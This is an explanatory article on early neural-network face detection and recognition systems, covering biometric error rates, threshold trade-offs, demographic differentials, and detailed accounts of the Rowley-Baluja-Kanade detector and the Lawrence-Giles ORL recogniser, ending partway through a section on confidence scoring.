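# Neural Networks in Face and Fingerprint Recognition: The Early Systems, Their Errors and Biometric Surveillance

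## What face and fingerprint systems do and how their errors are counted

Face recognition and fingerprint recognition are forms of biometrics, the practice of identifying people by measuring their bodies. Police forces, border agencies and phone makers use both. Most current systems use neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In the 1990s several research groups trained such networks to find faces in photographs, to name the person shown, and to sort or match fingerprints. Those networks were small, but they made the same kinds of mistake as current systems, and the same few terms are used to count the mistakes of both.

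### Four tasks that people often confuse

Face detection means finding the faces in an image without identifying them. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around each face before focusing. *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (Turk and Pentland, 1991) gives the example of an automatic film-developing machine, which has to locate any faces in a picture because green is an acceptable color for grass but not for a face.

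Classification puts an image into one of a fixed list of categories. Examples are guessing a person's sex from a photograph and sorting a fingerprint by its broad pattern (arch, tented arch, left loop, right loop or whorl). The pattern narrows down whose print it might be but does not identify the person.

Verification, or 1:1 comparison, checks a claimed identity against one stored record. Unlocking a phone with a face or thumb is a common example. Identification, or 1:N search, starts without a claimed identity and compares one image, the probe, with a database of N people, the gallery. A casino uses identification when it checks arriving guests against its list of banned gamblers.

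The public argument has confused face recognition with software that guesses traits such as gender. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) reported a large test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has produced much of the evidence on accuracy. They pointed out that two studies critics kept citing against face recognition had tested gender-guessing software, which did badly on black women. In his slides, Grother distinguishes between asking who is in an image and asking what one can tell about it.

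Unlike a classifier, a modern face recognition system has no built-in categories for particular people. A detector first finds the face, then a network turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person. The system compares two embeddings and produces a similarity score. Usually the network was not trained on photographs of either person.

### Before neural networks

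In the 1960s Woodrow Bledsoe had people mark points such as eye corners and the tip of the nose on photographs by hand, and a computer compared the distances between the points. Takeo Kanade automated every step in 1973. Fingerprint bureaus filed inked cards in cabinets by pattern type, and examiners compared likely matches by eye.

Turk and Pentland used whole images instead of measured features. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 brightness values, but faces resemble one another, so far fewer numbers can describe how they differ. The method averages a set of training faces, subtracts the average from each, and computes the patterns of variation that account for most of the remaining differences (the principal components). These patterns look like ghostly faces when displayed as pictures, so they are called eigenfaces. Any face is roughly the average plus some amount of each eigenface,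 and the system stores only those amounts. In many of their tests on 16 people, seven eigenfaces were enough. The system matches a new face to the person whose seven numbers are closest to its own.

Embeddings are similar to eigenfaces, but the network that produces them can learn from labelled photographs to ignore differences unrelated to identity. Eigenfaces capture whatever varies most in the pictures, whether or not it relates to identity. Using them, Turk and Pentland correctly classified about 96% of images when the lighting changed, but only 64% when head size changed.

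### What a neural network does

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The network takes pixel values as input and outputs scores or an embedding.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which measures how far the machine's output for a labelled example is from the correct one. For example, a single unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and 0.25 outputs 1 if the extra function is left out. If the correct output is 0 and the error is half the squared difference, calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight. That rate is the difference times the input, which is 1 for the first weight and 2 for the second. Subtracting a tenth of each rate from its weight gives new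 weights of 0.4 and 0.05, and the output falls to 0.5. Training repeats this adjustment many thousands of times over many examples.

In a network of several layers, most weights are far from the output. Backpropagation reaches them by starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers, computing how much each weight contributed to it. In *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe this as how large networks find structure in data. They compare the weights to knobs and say a typical system of that time could have up to hundreds of millions of them.

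With that many adjustable parameters, a network can memorise its training pictures, so researchers measure its accuracy only on test images kept out of training. To measure how well a face system handles new people, the test images must also show only people who do not appear in the training pictures.

A convolutional network adds an economy. Instead of giving every unit its own weight for every pixel, it slides one small grid of weights, a filter, across the whole image. Here is a four-by-four image, dark on the left and bright on the right, with a two-by-two filter:

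```
image        filter      output
0 0 9 9      -1  1       0 18 0
0 0 9 9      -1  1       0 18 0
0 0 9 9                  0 18 0
0 0 9 9
```

At each position, the filter multiplies its four weights by the pixels beneath them and adds the products. The result is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 18 over the edge and 0 over the flat areas. This filter responds to vertical edges anywhere in the image with four weights, whereas connecting 16 pixels to 9 outputs separately would take 144. A real layer has many filters, each producing its own output grid. When the input also has several grids, the layer uses a distinct filter for each and sums the results, as *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) sets out. In mathematics, a convolution flips the filter first, but according to the *Lecture Notes* (2023) on network architectures, the flip doesn't matter here because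 training finds the weights either way.

### Thresholds and the four error rates

A system reports a match when the similarity score is at or above a threshold that someone has chosen. It can report a false match or miss a true one, and testers count these errors differently for verification and for identification.

| Rate | Trials in the count | Error |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 1:1 comparisons of one person with themselves | Score below the threshold |
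| False match rate (FMR) | 1:1 comparisons of two different people | Score at or above the threshold |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | 1:N searches for people in the gallery | The search fails to return the right person |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | 1:N searches for people not in the gallery | The search returns anyone at all |

Suppose five comparisons of a person with themselves score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.52, and five comparisons of different people score 0.71, 0.58, 0.43, 0.30 and 0.12. (The scores are invented.)

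| Threshold | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold gets both errors to zero, because the software rates the pair of strangers at 0.71 as more alike than two of the genuine pairs. Only a better algorithm or better photographs would help. In Turk and Pentland's tests on real images, tightening the threshold until every name the system gave was correct left 19% of images unnamed under varied lighting, 39% under varied head orientation and 60% under varied head size. This is called rejection, and in practice it leaves the case to a person.

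The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error. A phone that fails to recognise its owner causes a short delay, which matters much less than unlocking for a stranger. In a visa-fraud search, a false positive can lead to a false accusation. Scores also have no standard scale. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some developers score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and a score should not be read as the probability of a match.

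Identification rates count searches, and one search contains many comparisons. If five strangers walk past a camera linked to a gallery of four people, the system makes 20 comparisons. If two of these, for two different strangers, reach the threshold, the false match rate is 2 in 20, or 10%, while the false positive identification rate is 2 in 5, or 40%. With most algorithms the gap widens as the gallery grows, so even a tiny false match rate can produce false alarms.

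Testers' choices also affect the reported error rates. NIST publishes miss rates rather than hit rates because a gate whose success rate falls from 98.5% to 97% turns away twice as many people, which few readers notice from the success rates. If the software cannot extract a face from a photograph, Grother and colleagues give the comparison a score of zero, so a failure of detection counts as a false non-match. The false match rate also depends on which strangers the testers compare. Random pairs often differ in sex, age and origin, which makes them easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised the false match rate a hundredfold. A low rate from random pairs is therefore a poor guide to how often the system would confuse two sisters, or two men of the same age from the same town.

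### Closed-set and open-set tests

In a closed-set test, everyone the testers search for is enrolled in the gallery, so the software only has to rank the right match first. Matching a class photograph to the school register is a closed-set problem. An open-set test also includes people who are not enrolled, for whom the correct response is no match. Checking a stadium crowd against a list of banned supporters is an open-set problem, and nearly everyone who passes the camera is not on the list.

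The 96% that Turk and Pentland reported for varied lighting is a closed-set figure. Every image showed one of the 16 enrolled people, and with the threshold effectively switched off, the system had to name someone each time. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat open-set search, which they call the watch list task, as the general case. Verification is the special case of a watch list with one person, and closed-set identification is the special case with no false alarm rate. A closed-set score is an upper limit, because adding a threshold to reject strangers can lower the share of enrolled people the system finds but cannot raise it. The score also depends on the size of the gallery, since picking the right face from 16 is easier than from 16,000.

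In police searches, the investigator often sets no threshold, and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever is in the probe. If that person is not in the gallery, all 50 are wrong. The false positive identification rate is therefore 100% by design, and avoiding a misidentification depends on the person who reviews the list.

### One threshold, two groups

Nearly all systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. That is enough to produce unequal errors between groups. If the ten invented scores above belong to group A, and group B's scores are each 0.08 higher, a threshold of 0.60 gives group A one false match in five and one false non-match in five. Group B has two false matches in five and no false non-matches. Raising the threshold to 0.70 lowers group B's false matches to one in five but raises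 group A's false non-matches to two in five.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that collects the agency's results by demographic group, attributes unequal false match rates to shifts of this sort in the score distributions, even when the photographs are good. In the 2019 tests, those rates often differed between groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred.

NIST calls such a gap a demographic differential, meaning a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age, and race or country of birth. The agency considers "bias" less precise because the word already has separate meanings in statistics, sociology and electrical engineering. Using the narrower term also requires saying which error rate differs. In the example, group B has a higher rate of one error and a lower rate of the other, and whether that is unfair depends on what a match leads to.

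Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies hide the effect by setting a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups have the same false match rate, and then comparing false non-matches. In this example, thresholds of 0.60 for group A and 0.68 for group B give both groups one error in five of each kind. The results no longer show the gap, though any real system running at a single threshold would still have it.

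## Finding faces in a picture: the Rowley, Baluja and Kanade detector

Henry Rowley, Shumeet Baluja and Takeo Kanade developed one of the best-known early neural networks for face detection at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Rowley was then a doctoral student, and Kanade had written a 1973 program that measured facial features automatically. The three published versions of the detector in 1995, 1996 and 1998. *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, 1998) gives the fullest account of the main system, which finds upright faces looking at the camera in grey-scale pictures.

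### Scanning the picture

The network takes in the brightness values of the 400 pixels in a 20-by-20 window. It outputs one number between −1 and 1, and the program treats anything above zero as a face. The program then shifts the window by a pixel and runs the network again, until it has covered the whole picture. This method, called sliding-window detection, reduces the search to deciding whether each square contains a face of a particular size.

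To find larger faces, the program shrinks the picture by a factor of 1.2 and scans it again, repeating until the picture is smaller than the window. A face 60 pixels wide fits the window after six reductions, because 1.2⁶ is about 3. Each reduced picture has 1/1.44 as many pixels as the one before, so all the pictures together have about 3.3 times as many pixels as the original (1 + 1/1.44 + 1/1.44² + ...). A picture of 320 by 240 pixels yields 246,766 windows.

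Nearly all of those windows contain no face. A network that wrongly reported a face in one window out of 10,000 would still mark about 25 false faces in that small picture. Much of the system's design is meant to keep the error rate far below that.

### Correcting the light

The same face has very different pixel values when lit from the left and from the right, so the program adjusts each window before passing it to the network. It first fits a function ax + by + c to the brightness values, where x and y are a pixel's position, choosing a, b and c to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The program then subtracts this function, which removes the steady change in brightness across the window. Suppose the left cheek has a brightness of 200 and the right cheek 110, and each eye is 40 darker than the skin around it. After the subtraction, both cheeks are near zero and both eyes are near −40.

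The second step, histogram equalisation, replaces each brightness value with its rank. If 30% of the pixels are as dark as a given pixel or darker, that pixel moves to 30% of the way up the scale. A low-contrast face then uses the full range from black to white. The program calculates both corrections from the pixels inside an oval, because the corners of the window may show background, then applies them to the whole window.

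A ramp can't describe a hard shadow down one side of the face. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, Rowley (1999) trained a separate network to compute an image that, added to the window, would make it look lit from the front. This worked on most faces, but it also turned many pictures of other things into faces, so the detector kept the simple ramp. When one side of a face is completely black, the correcting network has to fill in that half, and a network that can do that will also fill in half a face where there was none.

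### The network

The network has one layer of hidden units between its 400 inputs and its single output, and each hidden unit is connected to only part of the window. Four units take input from squares of 10 by 10 pixels, 16 from squares of 5 by 5, and six from overlapping horizontal stripes 20 pixels wide and 5 high. The units connected to stripes can respond to a mouth or a pair of eyes, and those connected to squares can respond to one eye, the nose or a corner of the mouth. Rowley reports in his thesis that the exact shapes do not matter, but that it is important to break the input into pieces instead of connecting every unit to the whole window.

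Network 1 has two sets of these 26 units, each with its own weights, and Network 2 has three. One set needs 4 × 100 + 16 × 25 + 6 × 100 = 1,400 connections to the pixels. Adding a connection from each unit to the output, and one adjustable constant per unit, brings this to 1,452. With a constant for the output unit, two sets make 2,905 connections and three make 4,357, the totals that Rowley and colleagues give. One of their captions lists 58 hidden units for Network 1, but the connection count matches only 52, the number in their results table.

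The same small network slides over the entire picture, so a nose in the top corner and a nose in the middle are processed with the same weights. Within the network, the hidden units do not share weights as those in a convolutional layer do.

### Training on faces

The team gathered nearly 1,050 photographs of faces and marked the eyes, the tip of the nose, and the corners and centre of the mouth on each by hand. To align the faces, a program rotated, scaled and shifted each one to fit a rough average position for each feature as closely as possible. It then computed a new average from the aligned faces and repeated the process, which settled within five rounds.

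A detector trained only on perfectly aligned faces would have been too strict, because the scanning window rarely lands exactly on a face. The team made 15 versions of each photograph, rotating it by up to 10 degrees, scaling it to between 90% and 110%, shifting it by up to half a pixel, and flipping some versions left to right. The shifts and scalings match the steps of the scan. The window moves one pixel at a time, so a face is never more than half a pixel from the nearest position, and successive scan sizes differ by a factor of 1.2, so a face is at most about 10% too large or too small. Rowley reported that larger rotations produced too many false detections for the network to be usable.

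### Training on everything else

Examples of non-faces are much harder to choose. Any picture without a face can supply them, but no one can list in advance the patches of leaves, brickwork or cloth that a half-trained network will mistake for a face. The team had 120 pictures of scenery, which contain 146,212,178 windows at all positions and sizes. One pass through these windows took nearly a day on a four-processor supercomputer, and training needs many passes.

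They borrowed a way round this from Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio at MIT. The method, called bootstrapping, lets the network's own mistakes pick the examples:

1. Make 1,000 images of random noise and use them as the first non-faces.
2. Train the network to output 1 for faces and −1 for non-faces.
3. Run it on a scenery picture that contains no faces. Every detection there is an error.
4. Pick up to 250 of these errors at random, add them to the non-faces, and go back to step 2, keeping the weights learned so far.

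A typical run ended with about 8,000 non-faces, or one in every 18,000 available windows. Some of them look a little like faces, and these near misses teach the network where the boundary between faces and non-faces lies. Random patches of sky would add little, because the network gets those right early on.

Rowley later tested whether the shortcut had made the detector less accurate by training two networks on all the scenery. Each training batch still had equal numbers of faces and non-faces, so he had to correct the network's output for how rare faces really are. If p is the output on a scale from 0 to 1, and f is the true share of windows that contain a face, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of a face is above one half only when p is greater than 1 − f. Rowley assumed that each face would be detectable in 27 windows (three positions across, three down and three sizes). That made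 f about one in 20,984, so the program could report a face only when the network's output was above 0.99995.

When two networks had to agree on a detection, those trained exhaustively found 71.0% of the faces in the main test set and made 5 false detections, while those trained by bootstrapping found 86.0% and made 31. The exhaustively trained networks made fewer detections overall, both correct and false, so the comparison doesn't show that they had learned faces better. Rowley suspected that a poor estimate of f and too little training explained their results, and he used bootstrapping for the rest of his work.

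### Removing false detections

Even after bootstrapping, a single network made hundreds of false detections on the test pictures. The team reduced them in two stages.

The program first merges detections. The network usually detects a real face in several neighbouring windows and at more than one size, because the versions of each face used in training made it tolerant of small shifts. A false detection often appears alone. The program therefore counts the detections in each small neighbourhood, discards them if the count is below a minimum, and replaces each remaining cluster with one detection at its centre. Where the resulting detections overlap, it keeps the one formed from the most detections and deletes the others, since faces seldom overlap in photographs. This last step fails when one person stands partly in front of another.

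The second stage, arbitration, combines several networks. Two networks trained on the same faces, but with different starting weights and a different order of scenery pictures, collect different mistakes as their non-faces. They end up detecting roughly the same faces but disagreeing about much of the clutter. The team tried four rules:

- AND reports a face only where both networks detect one.
- OR accepts a detection from either network.
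- Voting needs two networks out of three.
- In the last version, a small extra network receives the number of detections near each spot from three networks and makes the decision.

Under the AND rule, which required both networks to detect a face at exactly the same position and size, false detections fell to 79, from 945 for Network 1 and 862 for Network 2. Missed faces rose to 68, from 45 and 38. Sung had argued that voting works when detectors make independent errors, but these errors were far from independent. If the two networks had erred at random among 83 million windows, they would almost never have falsely detected a face in the same one, yet they did so 79 times. Some patches of scenery evidently resemble faces enough to set off any network trained this way, and adding more networks of the same kind won't remove those false detections.

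### How many faces it found

Test Set 1 had 130 pictures from the web, newspapers, photographs and television, with 507 frontal faces and 83,099,211 windows. The team chose some pictures because they were cluttered and contained no faces at all. These are seven of the 17 arrangements they tested:

| Arrangement | Faces missed | Faces found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 alone | 45 | 91.1% | 945 |
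| Network 1 with merging and overlap removal | 48 | 90.5% | 570 |
| System 12 (OR, two networks) | 49 | 90.3% | 185 |
| System 13 (voting, three networks) | 59 | 88.4% | 99 |
| System 11 (merging, then AND) | 70 | 86.2% | 23 |
| System 15 (small network decides) | 83 | 83.6% | 10 |
| System 10 (AND at the same spot, then strict merging) | 112 | 77.9% | 2 |

Rowley and colleagues preferred System 11. Moving from System 12 to System 11 loses 21 faces and removes 162 false detections, which is a good trade for most uses. Moving from System 11 to System 10 loses 42 more faces and removes 21 more false detections. System 15 did about as well as System 11 but needed four networks instead of two.

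System 11 made one false detection for every 3,613,009 windows. At that rate, it would find a false face in about one of every 15 pictures of 320 by 240 pixels. The rate depends heavily on what is in the background, so it would be lower for portraits with plain backgrounds.

Readers often know this detector by a single figure, the 90.5% detection rate given in the introduction to the 1998 article. The same sentence appears in the 1996 conference paper of the same title, *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, 1996), where 90.5% was the result for the OR arrangement, which also made 362 false detections. The detection rate means little without the number of false detections. A statistical detector by Antonio Colmenarez and Thomas Huang found as many as 98.0% of the faces in the same pictures, but it made 12,758 false detections.

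The second test used photographs from FERET, a US Army research programme that collected faces for testing recognition software. Each picture has one face, usually with good lighting and a plain background, and the team sorted the pictures by how far the head was turned from the camera.

| Head angle | Faces | Found by System 11 | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 1,001 | 99.2% | 12 |
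| 15 degrees | 241 | 99.6% | 3 |
| 22.5 degrees | 378 | 95.5% | 3 |

The same system therefore missed about one face in seven in everyday pictures and fewer than one in a hundred in studio portraits. It did slightly better on faces turned 15 degrees than on frontal ones, which Rowley and colleagues attributed to glasses reflecting light in the frontal pictures. But it missed one face out of 241 at 15 degrees and eight out of 1,001 face-on, so chance could easily explain the difference. The drop at 22.5 degrees is larger and is consistent with a training set of mostly frontal faces.

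### Speed

Running two networks on a 320 by 240 pixel picture took 383 seconds on a 200 MHz workstation. Nearly all of that time was spent classifying windows, so the team looked for ways to classify fewer of them.

They trained another network on a larger window of 30 by 30 pixels, with faces up to five pixels off-centre. This network only detected whether a face's centre lay within the middle 10 by 10 pixels, so its window could move ten pixels at a time and cover the picture in about a hundredth as many steps. It made many false detections, so the two original networks checked each candidate, and both had to agree. The program also scanned for large faces first and skipped smaller windows that overlapped any it found.

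This reduced the time to 7.2 seconds. The fast version found 76.9% of the faces in Test Set 1 with 8 false detections, close to the results of the very conservative System 10. For a fixed camera, the team cut the time to between two and four seconds by searching only the parts of the picture that had changed or were skin-coloured. The Viola-Jones detector of 2001 kept the sliding window and made it fast enough for live video.

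### The comparison with Sung and Poggio

Sung and Poggio's detector was the closest rival. It also slid a small window over the picture, but compared each window with 12 typical patterns, six of faces and six of non-faces. It measured two distances to each pattern and passed the 24 numbers to a small neural network or to a perceptron, a single unit with no hidden layer. Sung and Poggio trained it on 4,000 faces and nearly 47,500 non-faces, while the Carnegie Mellon group trained theirs on about 16,000 faces and 9,000 non-faces. Edgar Osuna, Robert Freund and Federico Girosi had tried another kind of classifier, the support vector machine. All three groups had results for the same 23 pictures, in which Rowley and colleagues counted 155 faces.

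| Detector | Faces missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| System 10 | 39 | 0 |
| System 11 | 24 | 8 |
| System 12 | 15 | 42 |
| Sung and Poggio, small network | 36 | 5 |
| Sung and Poggio, perceptron | 28 | 13 |
| Osuna, Freund and Girosi | 39 | 20 |

System 11 beats the perceptron version on both missed faces and false detections, but its lead on missed faces depends on six faces that Sung and Poggio had not marked. They had marked 149 faces in these pictures. Rowley's team marked 155 and assumed that the perceptron version had missed all six extra faces. If it had found them, it would have missed 22 faces to System 11's 24 and made 13 false detections to System 11's 8, and neither detector would be clearly better. In the 1996 abstract, Rowley's team claimed better performance than other systems. In the 1998 abstract, they claimed only comparable performance, which is what this evidence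 supports.

The network's advantage in computation is less doubtful. Rowley and colleagues estimated in 1996 that Sung and Poggio's distance calculations took about fifty times as many arithmetic operations per window as their network did.

### What it missed

To find out which parts of a face the network depended on, the team divided the 20 by 20 window into 100 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. They replaced one patch at a time with random noise across a set of test images and measured how much the network's error grew. Noise over the eyes increased the error most, followed by the nose and then the mouth. Real pictures showed the same pattern. The detector could sometimes find a face with only one eye visible, and covering the nose or mouth mattered less. *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, the first published version, reports that the detector rarely found a face with both eyes covered.

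The detector had trouble with glasses because glare on a lens makes the eyes look brighter than the rest of the face, whereas in the training photographs they were darker. The network had no examples of such glare to learn from. Most of the people whose frontal FERET portraits it missed were wearing glasses that reflected light into the camera.

The team also published sample pictures with notes on the errors. The detector missed one face because it was blurred, another because the chin was partly covered, and several because the heads were turned too far. The 1995 version missed babies with fingers in their mouths, which the team blamed on the lack of such pictures in the training data. It also missed a face because a false detection overlapped it and the overlap rule deleted the correct one. The two networks found a stylised drawing of a face at slightly different positions, so the AND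 rule rejected it. The detector did find other hand-drawn faces, although every training face was a photograph. In one web picture, System 11 found all 57 faces and made one false detection.

Lighting mattered more than these examples suggest. Rowley took 27 faces for which he could compute the appearance under any light, made 100 versions of each with random lighting, and trained two networks on them. Combined as in System 11, the networks found 50.5% of the faces in Test Set 1. When he repeated the experiment with the same 27 faces lit only from the front, the networks found 5.1%. Since the faces were the same, the difference came from the lighting. It also shows how much lighting variation the ramp and the histogram step leave for the network to handle.

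### Tilted and turned heads

The detector only tolerated a tilt of about 10 degrees either way, though people who watched demonstrations expected it to find faces at any angle. The simplest remedy would be to rotate the picture in steps of 20 degrees and run the whole scan 18 times. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998), in *Rotation Invariant Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, instead put another network, called a "router", in front of the detector. The router estimates the angle of the face in each window, and the program turns the window upright before passing it on. If the window contains no face, the estimated angle is meaningless, but this does little harm because the window still contains no face after it is rotated.

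The router described in the thesis has 36 output units, one for every 10 degrees, each trained to output the cosine of the difference between its own angle and the true one. The program treats each output as an arrow pointing in that unit's direction, adds the arrows, and takes the direction of the sum as the angle. Averaging angles directly would fail where the scale wraps round, since the average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which is upside down. On test images made from the training faces, 92% of the router's errors were within 10 degrees, about the most the detector could tolerate.

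Rowley tested the system on 50 pictures with 223 faces, most of them tilted:

| Method | Tilted faces found | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Upright detector | 13.0% | 11 |
| Router, then upright detector | 85.7% | 119 |
| Router, then networks retrained on turned scenery | 85.7% | 15 |
| Retrained networks at all 18 angles, no router | 92.4% | 67 |

The router turns every window, including those without faces, to the angle at which it looks most like a face. The original networks had not been trained on faceless windows turned this way, and retraining them on such windows removed most of the false detections.

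The router system did better on tilted faces but worse on Test Set 1. Counting four upside-down faces left out of the earlier results, it found 76.9% of the faces there, against 85.3% for the upright detector, because it usually misses a face when it gets the angle wrong. Its 85.7% on tilted faces depends heavily on one large picture, rotated by 30 degrees, which supplied 135 of the 223 faces, so the figure is a less reliable guide to tilted faces in general.

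Heads turned to the side were harder still to detect. A profile has fewer stable features than a frontal face. The most useful one is the outline, which differs from person to person and borders on whatever is in the background. Rowley trained separate networks for frontal, half-profile and full-profile views, and another network to choose between them. Many of his training pictures came from FERET, where the backgrounds are plain, and a network could have learned to detect the plain background instead of the face, so he cut the heads out and put them on randomly generated patterns. The finished system found 56.2% of 96 faces in a set of 53 pictures and made 118 false detections.

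### Whose faces were in the data

Rowley lists the sources of the training faces. Some were pictures of students, faculty and staff that Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists had put online. More than 400 were mug-shot-style portraits that Woodward Yang of Harvard had supplied from a face recognition project. The rest were tiny portraits of people at Usenix computing conferences. Rowley and colleagues do not say how many of the people were women, how old they were, or what skin tones they had.

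Rowley, Baluja and Kanade also give no error rates by skin tone, sex or age. They split the FERET results only by head angle, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether the detector missed some groups much more often than its 99.2% detection rate for frontal faces suggests.

The light correction should have made the detector somewhat less sensitive to skin tone, because it removes a face's overall brightness and stretches its contrast. But it can only stretch differences that the camera recorded, so a face photographed so dark that the eyes and skin have nearly the same value would still be hard to find. The failures that Rowley and colleagues traced, such as those involving glare on glasses or fingers in mouths, occurred with kinds of picture that were missing or scarce in the training set. The detector could also have failed on groups of people who were missing or scarce there,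 but testers only began to compare detectors' performance across skin tones years later.

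## Naming a face: the convolutional network of Lawrence, Giles, Tsoi and Back

The Carnegie Mellon detector could mark the faces in a photograph but could not tell one person from another. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, working with Ah Chung Tsoi and Andrew Back of the University of Queensland, built a system that identifies which of 40 known people a picture shows. *Face Recognition* (Lawrence, Giles and colleagues, 1996) describes the system and its tests in detail, and *Face recognition* (Lawrence, Giles and colleagues, 1997) presents the same main results in a journal.

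Most earlier work on naming faces with neural networks had used fewer than 20 people, often in carefully aligned pictures. A test on 40 people with varied poses and expressions was harder, though still small.

### The photographs

The pictures came from the Olivetti Research Laboratory (ORL) in Cambridge, England, where researchers took them between April 1992 and April 1994 for a face recognition project with the university's engineering department. According to AT&T Laboratories Cambridge's *The Database of Faces* (2002), the set has ten grey-scale pictures of each of 40 people, all 92 pixels wide and 112 high. Everyone is upright and roughly facing the camera, against a plain dark background. Some people smile, close their eyes or take off their glasses in some pictures but not others. Lawrence and colleagues add that heads tilt or turn by up to about 20 degrees and that face size varies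 by about 10%.

The ORL set was useful because several groups tested different methods on it. Researchers had often used their own pictures, which made results hard to compare. In 1993, for example, Roberto Brunelli and Tomaso Poggio recognised all 47 people in their own database by comparing patches of the pictures directly. No method discussed here did that well on the 40 people in the ORL set, most likely because Brunelli and Poggio's pictures were easier.

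Lawrence and colleagues randomly picked five of each person's pictures for training and kept the other five for testing, which gave them 200 training pictures and 200 test pictures. Random guessing would be wrong 97.5% of the time.

### Turning small patches into three numbers

A 92 by 112 pixel picture contains 10,304 brightness values. The program places a 5 by 5 pixel window over one corner and lists the 25 values inside it. It then moves the window four pixels along and repeats this, so neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel. This gives 23 positions across and 28 down, or 644 patches.

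The program then reduces each list of 25 numbers to three with a self-organising map, a type of neural network that Teuvo Kohonen introduced. The map here is a three-dimensional grid of nodes, and each node stores a reference patch of 25 values. The best version has eight nodes along each side, or 512 in total. For each patch of the picture, the program finds the node with the most similar reference patch and outputs that node's position in the grid. If the node is third along, seventh up and second back, the patch becomes the numbers 3, 7 and 2.

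The reference patches start out random. Training takes one sample patch x at a time, finds the closest node c, and adjusts every node i by the rule

```
m_i(t+1) = m_i(t) + h_ci(t) × [x(t) − m_i(t)]
```

where m_i is the node's reference patch and t counts the steps. The term in square brackets is the difference between the sample and the reference patch, and h decides how much of that difference the node makes up. A common choice is

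```
h_ci(t) = α(t) × exp(−d² / 2σ(t)²)
```

where d is the distance in the grid between node i and the closest node, α is the learning rate, and σ sets how far the adjustment spreads.

Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 1, and one pixel of the sample has a brightness of 140. If the closest node has a value of 100 for that pixel, the value moves halfway, to 120. A node next to it in the grid has an h of 0.30, so a value of 80 there rises to 98. A node three steps away has an h of only 0.006 and hardly changes.

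Because neighbouring nodes move together, they end up with similar reference patches. Lawrence and colleagues show a two-dimensional map before and after training. It begins as random patches and ends as shading patterns that change smoothly from one node to the next. If an image patch changes slightly, it therefore maps to the same node or one close by, and its three coordinates change little.

The map is trained without labels identifying the people in the pictures. Lawrence and colleagues first made 100,000 adjustments to put the nodes in order, the earliest of which spread across much of the grid, and then made 50,000 smaller ones. Adjusting a full-sized grid from the start takes much longer, so they started with a small grid and periodically doubled its size, giving each new node the average of its neighbours' values.

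Doing this for all 644 patches produces three maps of 23 by 28 numbers, one for each coordinate. This reduces the picture from 10,304 numbers to 1,932, and the three maps still have the layout of a face.

The team also tried replacing the self-organising map with principal components, the method behind eigenfaces. Eigenfaces apply it to whole faces, but here it only had to summarise patches of 25 pixels. In *Method and apparatus for object recognition*, a patent filed in 1996, Lawrence and Giles object that eigenfaces assume the average of two faces is also a face, which they say is untrue of whole faces. The map does not need that assumption, because its nodes can lie wherever patches are common.

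### The five layers

The three maps go into a convolutional network with five layers.

| Layer | Type | Grids | Size of each grid | Area each unit covers in the layer before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution | 20 | 21 × 26 | 3 × 3 |
| 2 | Averaging | 20 | 11 × 13 | 2 × 2 |
| 3 | Convolution | 25 | 9 × 11 | 3 × 3 |
| 4 | Averaging | 25 | 5 × 6 | 2 × 2 |
| 5 | Output | 40 | 1 × 1 | 5 × 6 |

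A three-by-three filter fits into 21 positions across a map 23 units wide and 26 down a map 28 units high, so its output is 21 by 26. Averaging over two-by-two blocks then halves each side, rounding up.

The averaging layers make the network less sensitive to exact position. If a feature such as the corner of an eye moves by one place, the average over the block often changes little. Units in later layers also cover more of the face. A unit in the fourth layer draws on a square about 41 pixels wide, nearly half the width of the original photograph.

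Lawrence and colleagues connected each grid in the third layer to a random 30% of the grids in the layer before it. This reduces the number of weights and can help the network recognize new pictures. The output layer still has 40 units with 750 inputs each, or 30,000 weights, compared with about 1,900 in the two convolutional layers. Training set all of these weights from 200 pictures.

Each of the 40 output units stood for one person. The training targets were 0.8 for the right person's unit and −0.8 for the other 39. The function on the output units approaches 1 and −1 but never reaches them, so with those values as targets the weights would keep growing. The outputs would then be close to 1 or −1 even when the network was wrong, and could not be used to tell doubtful answers from sure ones.

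The team tried ten random sets of starting weights, kept the set that did best on the training pictures, and updated it 20,000 times, once after each picture. This took about four hours on a 100 MHz workstation.

### Choosing a name and measuring confidence

The program first converts the 40 outputs into positive shares that add up to 1, using the softmax formula. The share for person i is e raised to that person's output, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all 40 people. The person with the largest share is the answer, and the program then computes

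```
confidence = y_m × (y_m − y_2m)
```

where y_m is the largest share and y_2m the second largest. Confidence is high only if one person has a large share and a clear lead over the next.

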